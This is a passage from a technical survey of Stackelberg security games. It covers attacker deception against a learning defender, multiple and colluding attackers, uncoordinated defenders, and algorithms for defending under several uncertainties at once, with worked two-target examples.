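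When an attacker may be pretending that $r = 9$, the defender takes a risk if she lowers coverage of target 2 slightly below 5/6. An attacker who really has $r = 9$ then strikes target 2, and she gets −1.67 instead of 1.67. She does better to shift the coverage slightly up or down at random, so that a real $r = 9$ attacker strikes each target half the time. An impostor who copies him averages 0, no more than he would get by being honest. She then gets 5 from the attacker who would have lied and 0 from the real $r = 9$ attacker, compared with 1.67 from either if she trusts what she sees. The random shift is worth using unless she thinks the chance of a real $r = 9$ attacker is above two-thirds.

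Gan and colleagues use a similar random rule when the possible attacker types are unknown or too numerous to list. The rule favours targets that are better for the defender, with probabilities taken from the quantal response formula. If the defender can list the types, a fast algorithm finds the policy with the best worst-case ratio between what she gets and what she would have got if attackers had been honest. Finding this policy is NP-hard in general Stackelberg games.

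In tests of both methods on random games, most with 100 possible attacker types, ignoring manipulation reduced the defender's utility very little when all the types were random. When the list included a type whose preferences were the exact opposite of hers, ignoring manipulation reduced her utility much more, and the best policy sometimes recovered nearly all of the loss. So before she adopts such a policy, she should consider whether an attacker could plausibly pass for someone who simply wants to hurt her. A terrorist group probably could, but a poacher who ignored valuable animals to make trouble for the rangers would be less convincing.

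### Would real attackers have the patience?

To deceive a learning defender, an attacker has to give up good attacks now for better ones later. Gan and colleagues leave out this loss because they expect the learning phase to be short compared with what follows, an assumption that is more reasonable for some lies than for others.

In the two-target game, suppose the defender searches for the right coverage by halving the range seven times. An attacker who pretends that $r$ is 9 loses about 0.66 points over those seven attacks, compared with answering honestly. He then gains 0.67 on every later attack against the resulting plan, so one such attack recovers the loss. If he pretends to be careless, he earns −0.2 rather than 0.2 on each of 20 false attacks, a total loss of 8 points. He then gains only 0.14 on each later attack, so he needs nearly 60 of them to break even.

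The attacker also has to survive, and in the first case three of his seven attacks are on a target he knows is guarded at least 75 per cent of the time. A smuggling ring can absorb the loss of a few couriers, but a group that plans one large attack can't use this kind of deception.

The mental demands are probably a bigger obstacle. The attacker has to know what the defender values, how she learns, and how she will plan after each false lesson. In the Guards and Treasures experiments, two-thirds of players failed to pick the best gate even with all the numbers on the screen. Nguyen, Sinha and He accept that deception is this demanding and expect only perfectly rational attackers to try it, so their model includes just one such attacker. Even a perfectly rational attacker may not find deception worthwhile. If several poachers use the same park, they all benefit when the rangers leave a good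 area open, but only the deceiver makes the sacrifice needed to mislead the rangers.

These tests used only simulated deceivers, so they don't show how often real people would attempt deception. The risk is most serious on computer networks, where an intruder can automate both the calculation and the false attacks and loses little if an attempt fails. The same conditions also let a defender collect enough attacks to learn from.

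## Several attackers or several defenders

The standard solution assumes one attacker who strikes once and one defender who controls every guard. But attackers can work in groups and strike several targets on the same day. A group of poachers could also share the burden of misleading the rangers, which a lone poacher has little reason to take on when every other poacher in the park benefits. Several agencies may guard the same port or stretch of sea, each with its own schedule and priorities.

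### Several attacks at once

In the two-target game, the defender gets 5 from a single attack because she can steer the attacker to target 1. She can't do this if he strikes both targets on the same day. She then expects $10c_1$ from the attack on target 1 and $-10c_1$ from the attack on target 2, so her total is 0 however she divides the guard's time. If she thinks a double attack has probability $p$, every plan earns her $1-p$ times what it earns against a single attack, so her best plan is the same but earns less.

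The plan does change if the attacker can choose between one attack and two. Suppose striking both targets brings him an extra 0.2, because it makes his group look stronger. With coverage of $0.5-d$ at target 1 and $0.5+d$ at target 2, he expects $2d$ from striking target 1 alone and 0.2 from striking both. The defender can limit him to one attack by setting $d$ to 0.1, which earns her 4. If $d$ is smaller, he strikes both and she gets 0.

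Korzhyk and colleagues study an attacker who must make a fixed number of attacks, each on a different target, with payoffs summed across targets. *Additive Security Games* (2022) explains that summing payoffs allows a compact description of the game and fast algorithms, and that researchers have studied games with non-additive payoffs much less. Payoffs are non-additive if, for example, two bridges are the only routes across a river, because losing both is far worse than twice the loss of one.

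Even with additive payoffs, a second attack can change the best plan completely. In this example from Korzhyk and colleagues, the defender has one guard.

| | Defender, covered | Defender, uncovered | Attacker, covered | Attacker, uncovered | Coverage, one attack | Coverage, two attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target 1 | 0 | −2 | 5 | 6 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Target 2 | −9 | −10 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0.5 |
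| Target 3 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

A single attack always falls on target 1, which is worth at least 5 to the attacker even when guarded, so the defender keeps the guard there. If she does the same against two attacks, the second falls on target 2 and she gets −10. If she instead splits the guard's time between targets 1 and 2, target 2's value to the attacker drops to 3, the same as target 3's. Under the usual tie-breaking rule, the second attack then falls on target 3, and she gets −2.

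This split is not a Nash strategy, because an attacker who can't see the plan strikes targets 1 and 2 whatever the defender does, and a guard saves her 2 points at target 1 but only 1 at target 2. With two attacks, the defender therefore needs to know whether the attacker is watching. She doesn't need to know this with one attack and guards who can go anywhere, because a Stackelberg strategy is then always a Nash strategy too.

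In this example, though, wrongly assuming that the attacker isn't watching is much worse than wrongly assuming that he is. If she splits the guard's time and he isn't watching, she gets −10.5 instead of −10. If she keeps the guard at target 1 and he is watching, she gets −10 instead of −2. Splitting the guard's time is therefore better if the chance that he is watching is above about 6 per cent.

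Korzhyk and colleagues also give a condition under which the problem doesn't arise. Suppose the attacker makes $L$ attacks and the defender's Stackelberg plan is the same as for one attack. If each target is attacked with probability at most $1/L$ in the one-attack Nash equilibrium, multiplying these probabilities by $L$ gives an equilibrium for $L$ attacks with the same defence. Three identical targets and two attacks meet the condition, because a single attack falls on each target with probability $1/3$, which is below $1/2$.

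Many games don't meet this condition. In the paper's random games, the share in which the Stackelberg strategy wasn't also a Nash strategy rose sharply with a second attack and stayed high with three attacks across a wide range of settings. The share must eventually fall to zero as attacks are added, because an attacker who can strike every target has no choice of targets.

### Attackers who join forces

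Attackers can also cooperate while working in separate areas. *Toward Addressing Collusion among Human Adversaries in Security Games* (Gholami, Wilder and colleagues) mentions poachers who share storage and transport, and US payday lenders who work with Native American tribes because the tribes are exempt from state regulation. *Coalitional security games* (Guo, An and colleagues, 2016) models attackers who communicate and form coalitions, which can greatly increase their ability to attack.

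Gholami, Wilder and colleagues (2016), in *A Game Theoretic Approach on Addressing Collusion among Human Adversaries*, ask how a defender can keep two attackers from joining forces. Each attacker has his own set of targets and strikes one of them. If both agree to collude, they share their winnings equally, and each successful attack earns an extra ε, which the defender loses. If $s$ of the two attacks succeed, each colluder gets

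$$\frac{U_1 + U_2 + s\varepsilon}{2},$$

where $U_1$ and $U_2$ are what the two attacks would have earned separately.

The defender can discourage collusion by guarding one attacker's targets more lightly, so that he would lose by sharing. Suppose that in the two-target game attacker A can reach only target 1, attacker B can reach only target 2, and ε is 1. One attack succeeds each day, because the guard can be at only one target. If the attackers collude, they expect 1 point in total, or half a point each. If they work alone, A expects $2d$ and B expects $-2d$. When the guard is at target 1 less than a quarter of the time, $d$ is above 0.25 and A refuses to collude, although B would still like to. The defender is no worse off for guarding target 1 so lightly, because the two attacks give her 0 under any plan, and she avoids losing the extra point to colluders.

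Gholami and colleagues prove that when both attackers have the same rewards available, a gap of 2ε between what each could earn alone is always enough to stop collusion. A smaller gap is enough if the attackers choose well-guarded targets, because colluders then collect the bonus less often. In the two-target version, the gap is $4d$ and only has to exceed ε.

This defence relies on the attackers splitting their gains equally. At $d = 0.3$, A expects 0.6 alone and B expects −0.6, but together they still expect 1 point. If A takes 0.8 and B takes 0.2, both do better than alone. Attackers who can bargain after seeing the coverage will always find such a split, because collusion raises their total as long as any attack might succeed. Gholami (2019) notes in *Predicting and Planning against Real-world Adversaries* that the algorithms can handle other splits, but the defender would have to know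 the split before choosing her plan.

### Who actually colludes?

Gholami and colleagues tested how people respond to unequal treatment by having online workers play poachers in a park with nine cells on each side. The reward in each cell was the number of hippos there, the penalty for being caught was 1 point, and ε was 1. One layout had three guards and the other had four. Players saw the odds and payoffs on both sides, said whether they wanted to collude, and then chose a cell for their snare.

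The other poacher, called Alice or Bob, was a computer program that agreed to collude only when it had the worse side. The experiments had 700 players, with about 50 new ones for each coverage plan. Each player earned 50 cents plus a bonus of 4 cents to $1.32.

Perfectly rational attackers would stop colluding once the gap between the two sides reached 0.9 points in one layout and 0.8 in the other. Gholami and colleagues tested gaps of 0, 1, 2 and 3 points with human players. As the gap grew, the share of players on the better side who wanted to collude fell gradually instead of dropping to zero at 1 point. Most players on the worse side wanted to collude whatever the gap, although some refused an offer that could only help them. The defender therefore needed a larger gap against people than the 1.5 points that worked best against rational attackers.

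Gholami and colleagues suggest two reasons for this behaviour. People may dislike unequal outcomes even when they are ahead, and some cultures place more weight on the group than others do. But the players could not talk to their partner, whom they believed to be a stranger. Real poachers may be relatives or neighbours, or may fear what a partner would do if they backed out, so their partnerships could be harder to break.

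The researchers fitted separate SUQR weights, with a curve for perceived risk, to four groups: colluders and non-colluders on the better and worse sides. The results varied greatly between the two layouts. For colluders on the better side, raising a cell's coverage from 50 to 60 per cent cut the odds of an attack there by about 97 per cent in one layout and 63 per cent in the other. The weight on the penalty was 0.3 in all eight fits, but every cell had the same penalty, so the fits could not measure how players responded to it. Even so, Gholami reports that plans based on the fitted behaviour did better against people than plans for rational attackers.

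Later experiments cast doubt on whether the defender should always try to prevent collusion. *Imbalanced Collusive Security Games* (Ou, Tambe and colleagues, 2018) reports experiments with 1,800 people, including some in which the attackers' available rewards differed from the start. Under a model of rational attackers, the defender's best strategy was always to break up the partnership. Under a model fitted to human behaviour, this was the best strategy only when the attackers' rewards were unequal. When the rewards were equal, collusion was too hard to prevent under that model, and the defender did better to concentrate on limiting the damage.

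### Two owners and one burglar

Defenders who act separately can make each other worse off even when they all want every attack to fail. Suppose two neighbours each own a warehouse. A burglar learns how often each warehouse is guarded and breaks into the one guarded less often, or picks one at random if they are guarded equally often. A break-in costs the owner 10 if the warehouse is unguarded that night and nothing otherwise. A full-time guard costs 6 over the period in which the burglar strikes once, and a part-time guard costs proportionally less.

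With no guards, each owner expects to lose 5. But if one hires a guard for one night in a hundred, she pays 0.06 and sends the burglar next door. Her neighbour then expects to lose 10, so he hires a guard for two nights in a hundred, and she responds with three. This continues until both have a guard every night and pay 6 each. Neither can then cut back without attracting the burglar, although both would be better off with no guards.

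A single owner of both warehouses would minimise their total cost. If both have a guard on a fraction $x$ of nights, the total is $10(1-x) + 12x = 10 + 2x$. This rises with $x$, so she would hire nobody, though she would hire guards if they were cheap enough.

| Cost of a full-time guard | Joint plan | Total cost | Separate owners | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Two full-time guards | 8 | Two full-time guards | 8 |
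| 6 | No guards | 10 | Two full-time guards | 12 |
| 12 | No guards | 10 | No stable outcome | – |

When a full-time guard costs 12, the owners never settle on fixed levels of coverage. As coverage approaches every night, it costs more than the 10 an owner would lose by having no guard, so one of them stops using a guard. The other then needs only a little coverage and cuts back, after which the owners start raising coverage again.

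The waste grows with the number of owners. If ten owners face one burglar and each pays 6 for a full-time guard, they spend 60 in total to prevent a single loss of 10.

*Stackelberg Security Games with Multiple Uncoordinated Defenders* (Gan, Elkind and Wooldridge, 2018) describes a series of earlier papers, including a survey by Lou and colleagues, with a similar structure in which each defender protects only her own targets and the attacker breaks ties at random.

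### Agencies that guard the same targets

Separate defenders can also waste guards by sending them to the same place. Suppose two agencies have one guard each and want to protect three equally valuable targets. With a joint schedule, the guards never overlap, and each target is covered with probability 2/3. If each agency picks a target at random every day, they choose the same one a third of the time, and the probability falls to 5/9.

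The two agencies can recover more than half of this loss by dividing the territory once, without sharing daily schedules. One agency covers only targets 1 and 2, and the other covers only targets 2 and 3. If each spends about 62 per cent of its time at the target it has to itself, each of the three targets is covered about 62 per cent of the time. Jiang and colleagues had earlier studied separate defenders with identical interests.

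Gan, Elkind and Wooldridge model several defenders who may value targets differently. Their examples are action against oil theft in the waters between Singapore, Indonesia and Malaysia, and US ports where the Coast Guard and local police patrol independently. Each defender has a fixed number of guards and can send them to any target. The defenders choose their plans at the same time, then the attacker sees the resulting coverage and strikes one target.

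The usual tie-breaking rule fails with several defenders. A single defender can expect an indifferent attacker to choose the target she prefers, because removing a little coverage there would make him strictly prefer it. Two defenders may prefer different targets, and if each removes coverage from the one she prefers, at least one of them will be wrong about where he attacks. Gan, Elkind and Wooldridge therefore have each defender expect the attacker to choose the tied target that is worst for her.

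With this rule, there may be no exact equilibrium, and deciding whether one exists is NP-hard. But if every defender wants every attack to fail, then for any positive amount, however small, there is an approximate equilibrium in which no defender can gain more than that amount by changing her plan. An efficient algorithm can approximate the plans that the defenders approach as the amount shrinks.

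To explain these plans, Gan, Elkind and Wooldridge compare the targets to connected water tanks and coverage to the water. The water settles at a common level, so every target with some coverage is equally attractive to the attacker. If one target had more coverage than this requires, a defender could move some of it to a target that needed it. Starting from such a plan, one defender can remove a little coverage from a suitable target so that the attacker strictly prefers that target. No other defender can then gain much by luring him elsewhere.

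The result may fail if a defender wants some attacks to succeed, such as a state that wants pirates to seize a rival's tankers. It also applies only to defenders who already have their guards, which excludes the warehouse owners, who have to pay for each extra night. When a full-time guard costs 12, the owners have no equilibrium in fixed levels of coverage, and no approximate one either if the allowed margin is very small.

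### Defenders who know the attacker only roughly

Mutzari, Aumann and Kraus (2022), in *Robust Solutions for Multi-Defender Stackelberg Security Games*, object that these solutions are fragile because they depend on exact ties, so a small error in the attacker's payoffs can change every defender's result. Under the pessimistic rule, defenders also expect attacks on different targets, although there will be only one attack. Planning for the worst case, as a single defender might, doesn't solve the problem, because the worst case for one defender may be good for another.

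They assume instead that the attacker's choice changes smoothly with his expected payoffs. The defenders need to know only that he attacks any target worth at least δ less than the best with probability below ε, for small δ and ε. Quantal response with a high enough λ meets this condition, but the defenders don't have to know the exact formula. But the model does assume that the relative odds of attacks on two targets don't depend on the other targets, an assumption that Mai and Sinha criticise in quantal response.

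Mutzari and colleagues prove that an approximate equilibrium then always exists and remains one after small changes to the game. They also show how to construct it efficiently. Defenders can do substantially better in these solutions than in the earlier ones, because they no longer plan for attacks that won't happen.

The warehouses show why a smooth response helps. Suppose the burglar follows quantal response and gets the same payoffs as the attacker in the two-target game, 1 for a success and −1 for a failure. One extra night of guarding now moves only some of the risk next door. If a full-time guard costs $h$, neither owner gains from a small change when both cover a fraction

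$$x = 1 - \frac{h-5}{5\lambda}$$

of nights. At λ = 2, this gives 90 per cent when $h$ is 6 and 30 per cent when $h$ is 12. The more expensive guards no longer cause an endless chase, although each owner still bears a cost of 7.1, compared with 5 under the joint plan. If λ is above about 5, this balance fails at $h = 12$, because an owner does better to have no guard at all.

### Agreements between defenders

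Defenders may be able to avoid this waste by pooling their guards. Mutzari and colleagues use a model in which any group of defenders can form a coalition and act as one. If a group leaves an agreement, the remaining defenders see its new plan and may retaliate. An agreement is stable if no group can leave it and be sure that every member will gain, whatever the remaining defenders do.

By this standard, the warehouse owners can sustain a plan with no guards when a full-time guard costs 6. If one owner breaks the agreement by hiring a guard for one night in a hundred, her neighbour can hire one for two, and she then expects to lose almost 10. A full-time guard would protect her from this retaliation, but would cost more than the 5 she expects to lose under the agreement. The threat is also believable, because the neighbour would rather pay for a few nights than face the burglar. But it works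 only if he finds out and responds before the burglar strikes.

Mutzari and colleagues prove that an approximately stable agreement of this kind always exists and give an efficient way to find one. Under stricter definitions of stability, a stable agreement may not exist. *Coalition Formation in Multidefender Security Games* (2021) shows that finding every stable agreement is NP-hard, but a fast algorithm can work out how a given coalition could gain by leaving.

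Defenders can also cooperate without merging. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) discusses two players who compete separately against a common opponent, each with a limited budget. They may form an alliance, reveal information or hand over some of their resources, options that don't exist in a model with one player on each side.

### When a model can leave coordination out

If several attackers choose their targets independently and payoffs add up, the defender can plan for one attack and multiply her expected payoff by the number of attackers. In the two-target game, two rational attackers who respond independently to the nudged plan both attack target 1, which gives her 9.8. If they coordinate to strike both targets, she gets 0. So she needs to find out whether they coordinate.

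Attack records can help to show whether attackers choose their targets independently. Suppose that there are two attacks on each of 100 days, with 140 in total on target 1 and 60 on target 2. If the attackers choose independently, about 42 days should have one attack on each target, and the number would rarely exceed 52 by chance. If there are 60 such days, the attackers are probably dividing the targets between them. They might be avoiding each other as rivals instead of cooperating, but the one-attack model is wrong in either case. Attacks that fall on the same nights are weaker evidence of coordination, since poachers who have never met could all choose to go out under a full moon.

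Changing coverage in one area and watching attacks in another is a better test for collusion between attackers in separate areas than looking at the timing of attacks. If the attackers can't move between areas and have no connection, attacks in the second area should stay the same, so a change there suggests that they share profits or information. If they can move, the defender would need other evidence, such as shared buyers or transport.

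The defender can treat several agencies as one if they follow a joint schedule and agree on what matters most. She can also model an agency on its own if attackers never choose between its targets and another agency's. Patrol logs will show whether guards from different agencies often meet at one target while other targets are unguarded. Attack records may show the same pattern as with the warehouse owners, where extra patrols at one site push attacks to the next, and spending rises at both while the total number of attacks stays the same.

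## Computing a defence under several uncertainties at once

A defender is usually unsure of several things about an attacker at once, and correcting for each one separately may not protect her. In the two-target game, she can cover target 1 with probability 0.44 to allow for an attacker who values success at target 2 at up to 1.5, or with probability 0.4 to allow for errors of up to 0.1 in the coverage he observes. Even the more cautious plan, 0.4, can fail when both problems occur together. Suppose he values success at target 2 at 1.5 and misjudges coverage by 0.1 at each target, so that 0.4 at target 1 and 0.6 at target 2 both look like 0.5. He then expects 0 from attacking target 1 and 0.25 from attacking target 2, so he attacks target 2 and the defender gets −4.

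### How corrections add up and conflict

To withstand both errors together, the defender has to lower coverage of target 1 to 0.34. She has to lower it again for each further error she allows for.

| Errors allowed for | Coverage of target 1 | Guaranteed payoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 5 |
| Reward at target 2 of up to 1.5 | 0.44 | 4.44 |
| Also observation errors of up to 0.1 | 0.34 | 3.44 |
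| Also execution errors of up to 0.1 | 0.24 | 1.44 |
| Also a COBRA margin of 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.33 |

The last plan is hardly better than leaving target 1 unguarded. It protects her on a day when all four errors reach their limits in the worst direction. If each error independently had a one-in-twenty chance of doing so, that would happen about six times in a million.

Correcting for two errors can also require opposite changes in coverage. If the attacker values success at target 2 at 1.5 but minds being caught twice as much as the model assumes, he still attacks target 1 when its coverage is 0.46. A defender who corrects only for the higher value of target 2 moves more coverage than she needs to. In other games, protecting against one error can expose her to another. In Guards and Treasures, for example, COBRA left a gate unguarded and some players chose it.

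### Limits on every error

Nguyen, Jiang and Tambe (2014), in *Stop the Compartmentalization*, combine the earlier worst-case methods into one. The defender states how far each of the attacker's rewards and penalties could be from her estimate (α and β), how far actual coverage could be from the plan (γ), and how far perceived coverage could be from actual coverage (η). The lowest and highest values that the attacker could put on target $t$ are then

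$$U_{\min}(t) = (1 - c_t^+)(R_a(t) - \alpha) + c_t^+(P_a(t) - \beta),$$

$$U_{\max}(t) = (1 - c_t^-)(R_a(t) + \alpha) + c_t^-(P_a(t) + \beta),$$

where $c_t^+ = c_t + \gamma + \eta$ and $c_t^- = c_t - \gamma - \eta$, kept between 0 and 1.

As in the interval method and RECON, a rational attacker never chooses a target whose highest value is below another target's lowest. For an attacker who makes mistakes, the method adapts monotonic maximin and assumes only that he attacks target A at least as often as target B if A's lowest value is at least B's highest. The defender maximises her worst payoff over all attack patterns that satisfy these conditions, assuming that actual coverage at whichever target he attacks is as low as γ allows.

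Computing the defence is difficult because the conditions change with the coverage plan. The exact algorithm, URAC, divides the possible plans into regions where the same conditions hold, and searches all the regions with one mixed-integer program. With every kind of uncertainty present, it took 85 seconds for nine targets. A much faster algorithm for rational attackers extends the trial-payoff search used for payoff intervals. With both payoffs and coverage uncertain, it solved games with 320 targets in 0.05 seconds, while a fast version of RECON, which allows only for uncertain coverage, took 144 seconds.

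In random games with six targets, payoffs between −10 and 10, and small errors of every kind, URAC guaranteed the defender 0.19 on average. The interval method guaranteed −0.06, RECON −0.26 and monotonic maximin −0.97, although Nguyen and colleagues had tuned the first two for their best performance. URAC was bound to score highest because it optimises the worst case, which is what the test measured. The gaps still indicate how much protection the separate methods fail to provide.

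With a rational attacker, this method gives the 0.24 plan in the two-target game. But if the attacker may also make mistakes, the weak condition on his behaviour allows him to choose at random, and the method gives the maximin strategy, which keeps the guard permanently at target 2. The interval method also gave the maximin strategy in the random games when it allowed for errors of 5 points in each payoff.

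### Probabilities for every error

A defender who can assign probabilities to the errors does not have to plan for unlikely combinations of them. *A Unified Method for Handling Discrete and Continuous Uncertainty* (Yin and Tambe, 2012) draws random samples, each fixing the attacker's payoffs, the execution error and the observation error, and treats each sample as one attacker type in a Bayesian game. This works because an observation error has the same effect as a change in payoffs. In the two-target game, an attacker who sees 0.1 too much coverage at target 1 behaves like one who sees correctly but gets 0.2 less from attacking there.

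A good approximation needs many samples, and earlier algorithms could not solve a game with 50 types in an hour, even when each player had only five actions. Yin and Tambe's algorithm, HUNTER, searches a tree in which each branch fixes the target that one type attacks. It calculates an upper limit on the defender's payoff for each branch and drops the branch if it has already found a plan with a higher payoff than that limit.

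In their example, one guard protects two targets. The defender gets 1 for a capture, 0 if she loses target 1 and −1 if she loses target 2. Every attacker loses 1 if caught and gains 1 from success at target 1, but only 16 per cent of attackers also gain 1 from success at target 2. The rest gain nothing there. HUNTER first finds a plan that earns about 0.51 by putting the guard at target 1 two-thirds of the time, and calculates that no plan can earn more than 0.56. It then splits the search according to which target the 16 per cent attack. If they attack target 1, no plan earns more than 0.5, so HUNTER drops that branch. If they attack target 2, no plan can earn more than the first one does, so the search ends.

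This plan leaves the other 84 per cent of attackers indifferent between the targets. If they chose target 2, the defender would get −0.33, so even a plan built to handle uncertainty needs a small adjustment to break the tie in the defender's favour.

HUNTER solved random games with 50 types in 18 seconds on average and games with 200 types in 19 minutes. In 30 random games with five targets and errors of up to 0.1 in both execution and observation, HUNTER with 100 samples beat RECON and a version of COBRA without anchoring every time, but by less than 1 point on average, with payoffs from −100 to 100. The test errors came from the distribution assumed in HUNTER.

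Using probabilities makes a larger difference in the two-target game. Suppose $r$, the reward at target 2, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5, and the execution and observation errors are equally likely to be anywhere within 0.1 of zero, all independently. The best plan covers target 1 with probability about 0.38. This leaves a 3 per cent chance of an attack on target 2 and gives the defender an average payoff of about 3.5. The robust plan for the same ranges covers target 1 with probability 0.24, which removes that risk but reduces the average payoff to 2.4.

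HUNTER's attackers never make mistakes. In principle, a modeller could add mistakes by giving each target's value a random error drawn from the distribution behind quantal response, but this would take many more samples.

The defender often has data on some errors and none on others. Yin (2012) notes in *Addressing Uncertainty in Stackelberg Games for Security* that past records may show how often patrols depart from their schedule, while the defender has little idea of what attackers can see. He proposes a hybrid model that assigns probabilities to the first kind of error and sets limits on the second, but leaves it for future work.

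*Computational adversarial risk analysis for general security games* (2025) extends the probabilistic approach to games described by influence diagrams, which show how the players' decisions and uncertainties affect one another. The choices may be continuous, such as how much to spend on protection. The method treats the defender's decision as a random quantity and samples it together with the outcomes, so that the best decision comes up most often.

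### Solving quantal response at scale

Quantal response already includes the attacker's mistakes, but it makes the defender's problem harder to solve. Her expected payoff is a ratio, $N(c)/D(c)$, with

$$N(c) = \sum_t e^{\lambda U_a(t)}\,U_d(t), \qquad D(c) = \sum_t e^{\lambda U_a(t)}.$$

This ratio can have many local peaks. An early method climbed from many random starting points and kept the best peak it found. Its plans got worse as the number of targets grew.

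Yang, Ordonez and Tambe (2012), in *Computing Optimal Strategy against Quantal Response in Security Games*, replace the climb with a series of checks on whether the defender can earn at least $v$. She can if some plan satisfies $vD(c) - N(c) \le 0$. The algorithm then tries a higher $v$ if the check succeeds and a lower one if it fails. In the two-target game with λ = 1, her payoff must be between 0 and 10. The checks fail at 5, 2.5 and 1.25, succeed at 0.63, 0.94 and 1.09, and fail at 1.17. These seven checks place her best payoff between 1.09 and 1.17, and the true value is 1.16.

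Each question still involves curved functions of coverage. PASAQ, the main algorithm, replaces each curve with a chain of straight segments. This turns the question into a mixed-integer linear program, which can include rules about which targets one guard can cover together. A companion algorithm, GOSAQ, changes the variables so that the function in each question has a single peak, and can get as close as the user likes to the best plan. But under such rules it loses this guarantee, and then slows down sharply as targets are added.

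Yang and colleagues prove that PASAQ's error shrinks in proportion to the length of the segments. But the constants in the proof grow exponentially with λ and the payoffs, and can exceed a billion for payoffs like those in the tests. The test results are better evidence for PASAQ. With ten or more segments, its plans were almost as good as GOSAQ's. It solved games with 200 targets and 12,000 allowed assignments of guards in less than four minutes, and the US Coast Guard's PROTECT system uses it.

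*Designing Better Resource Allocation Strategy against Human Adversaries in Security Games* (Yang, 2012) lists two remaining limits. PASAQ handles only one type of attacker, and it needs a complete list of the defender's possible assignments. The list is unnecessary if guards can go anywhere, but for a large airline it may be too long to write out.

### Quantal response as insurance

In an August 2026 study, Rahman and colleagues examined whether a plan designed for a quantal attacker also protects a defender who has the wrong model. Their defender places a decoy on one machine in a computer network, and the attacker picks a machine to attack. They used a network of 8 machines and one of 16, in which most of the systems have duplicates. The machines have real, published vulnerabilities, including the Log4Shell flaw in logging software, the Ripple20 flaws in networked devices, and flaws in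 an industrial controller and a medical camera. The payoffs come from a public system for rating how serious such flaws are. Rahman and colleagues scored both networks under two versions of that system, which makes four games.

In each game the defender planned for one of six values of λ between 0.5 and 50, and the attacker's true λ was one of the same six. The quantal plan beat the standard solution in all 144 combinations, 36 per game. In the larger network under the newer ratings, the gain was between 0.03 and 0.49 points on a payoff of about −77, or less than 1 per cent.

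The study's headline gains of 46 to 175 per cent come from a separate test on the larger network. Rahman and colleagues varied the rewards, penalties and costs to produce 25 configurations, and compared average payoffs against attackers with four values of λ. The quantal plan did best in all 25. That consistency is more informative than the size of the percentages, which depends on where the payoff scale has its zero. Adding 50 points to every outcome for the defender would change the percentages without changing any plan.

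The proof traces the advantage to ties, which a quantal attacker splits evenly. Let $T$ be the set of targets that tie for the attacker under the standard plan, $D_t$ the defender's payoff from an attack on target $t$, and $D^*$ the highest of these payoffs, which is the one the standard solution promises her. As λ grows, the amount by which the standard solution overstates her payoff approaches

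$$\Delta = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T}\bigl(D^* - D_t\bigr).$$

In the two-target game, $D_t$ is 5 at one target and −5 at the other, so Δ is 5. In the larger network under the newer ratings, five machines tie and the defender's payoffs for them differ by only 1.3 points, so Δ is about half a point. Under the older ratings, nine machines tie, and her payoffs range from −63.1 to −91.7. Her payoff according to the standard solution is −63.1, but she actually gets about −80.

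The two plans put decoys on nearly the same machines and differ mainly in how often they use each one. The same five machines also rank as the most important to protect in both models. The gain comes from small changes to the probabilities, as it does when the defender nudges coverage in the two-target game. Unfortunately, the study compares the quantal plan only with the standard solution without a nudge. A nudge would probably have recovered much of the gain against the most rational attackers but little against careless ones.

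The plan for λ = 2 also held up fairly well against attackers who did not follow quantal response. It beat the standard solution against 12 of 18 simulated attackers, including some with normally distributed errors and one who broke near-ties in the worst way for the defender. It did 0.12 to 0.24 points worse than the standard solution against four others and about the same against the remaining two. Three of those four usually chose the best target and otherwise picked at random, and the fourth assumed that the defender spread her decoys evenly. Planning for the average over all six values of λ, or for the worst of them, improved on the λ = 2 plan by only about 0.03 points on average.

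All of these attackers were simulated, and most were far more rational than people. The attacker's payoffs span about 150 points, compared with 20 in Guards and Treasures, so the λ values fitted to human players there would be roughly 0.07 to 0.12 on this scale. The lowest λ in the 144 combinations is 0.5. Because λ depends on the payoff scale, the study's suggested default of λ = 5 should not be used in a game with smaller payoffs. The study also covers only a single attack, with no learning, and both networks use the same eight vulnerabilities.

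### When both sides dislike uncertain conditions

Some uncertainty remains even if each side knows the other perfectly. A poacher who sets a snare doesn't know where the elephants will be that night, and nor do the rangers. Sinha (2026), in *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures*, gives each side its own attitude to this risk. In the main version, a player with risk aversion θ values an uncertain reward $X$ at

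$$\rho_\theta(X) = -\frac{1}{\theta}\log \mathbb{E}\bigl[e^{-\theta X}\bigr].$$

An even chance of 0 or 1 is worth 0.5 to a risk-neutral player, 0.38 at θ = 1 and 0.14 at θ = 5.

Such an attacker may strictly prefer to randomise, because spreading his attacks protects him against choosing the wrong target. Sinha proves that he has exactly one best response to each plan if his risk measure rewards combining gambles that pay off in different circumstances, as the formula above does, and if the targets that tie for him differ enough in when they pay off. The defender then needs no assumption about how he breaks ties, because his behaviour changes smoothly with her coverage.

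Sinha's model averages over the guards' positions, so its attacker is averse to uncertain conditions but not to the chance of meeting a guard. Qian and colleagues' risk-averse attacker is averse to both. In the two-target game, only the guard's position is uncertain, so Sinha's model does not break the tie.

Finding even an approximately optimal plan is NP-hard. Sinha offers an exact formulation for a commercial solver and a faster gradient method, whose guarantee holds only if it reaches the global optimum. Both reached a one-hour time limit on the largest games, which had up to 400 targets.

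He also built a game with ten targets, two patrol teams and simulated poachers, using 1,592 collar readings of elephants in Lobéké National Park in Cameroon. More risk-averse poachers spread their attacks more widely, and the best plan moved coverage towards places where elephants were often found. Sinha computed plans from the earlier 70 per cent of the readings and tested them on the rest. Planning for risk aversion helped most when each team could visit only one target, and the gain was close to zero when a team could visit several.

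### A stress test for the two-target game

The defender can compare plans by scoring each one against several attackers she considers possible. Each column below gives coverage of target 1, then target 2.

| Attacker | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.44 / 0.56 | 0.34 / 0.66 | 0.27 / 0.73 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly rational and informed | 5 | 4.4 | 3.4 | 2.7 |
| Quantal response with λ = 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
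| Worst observation error of up to 0.1 | −5 | −4.4 | 3.4 | 2.7 |
| Reward of 1.5 at target 2 | −5 | 4.4 | 3.4 | 2.7 |
| Both of the last two | −5 | −4.4 | 3.4 | 2.7 |

The standard plan is best only in the first row, and the first 5 in its column depends on a tie breaking in the defender's favour. The 0.44 plan accounts for the larger prize but fails if the attacker also misjudges coverage. If the defender is worried only about the worst observation error, she should prefer the 0.44 plan to the 0.34 plan only if she is at least 89 per cent sure that the attacker sees coverage accurately.

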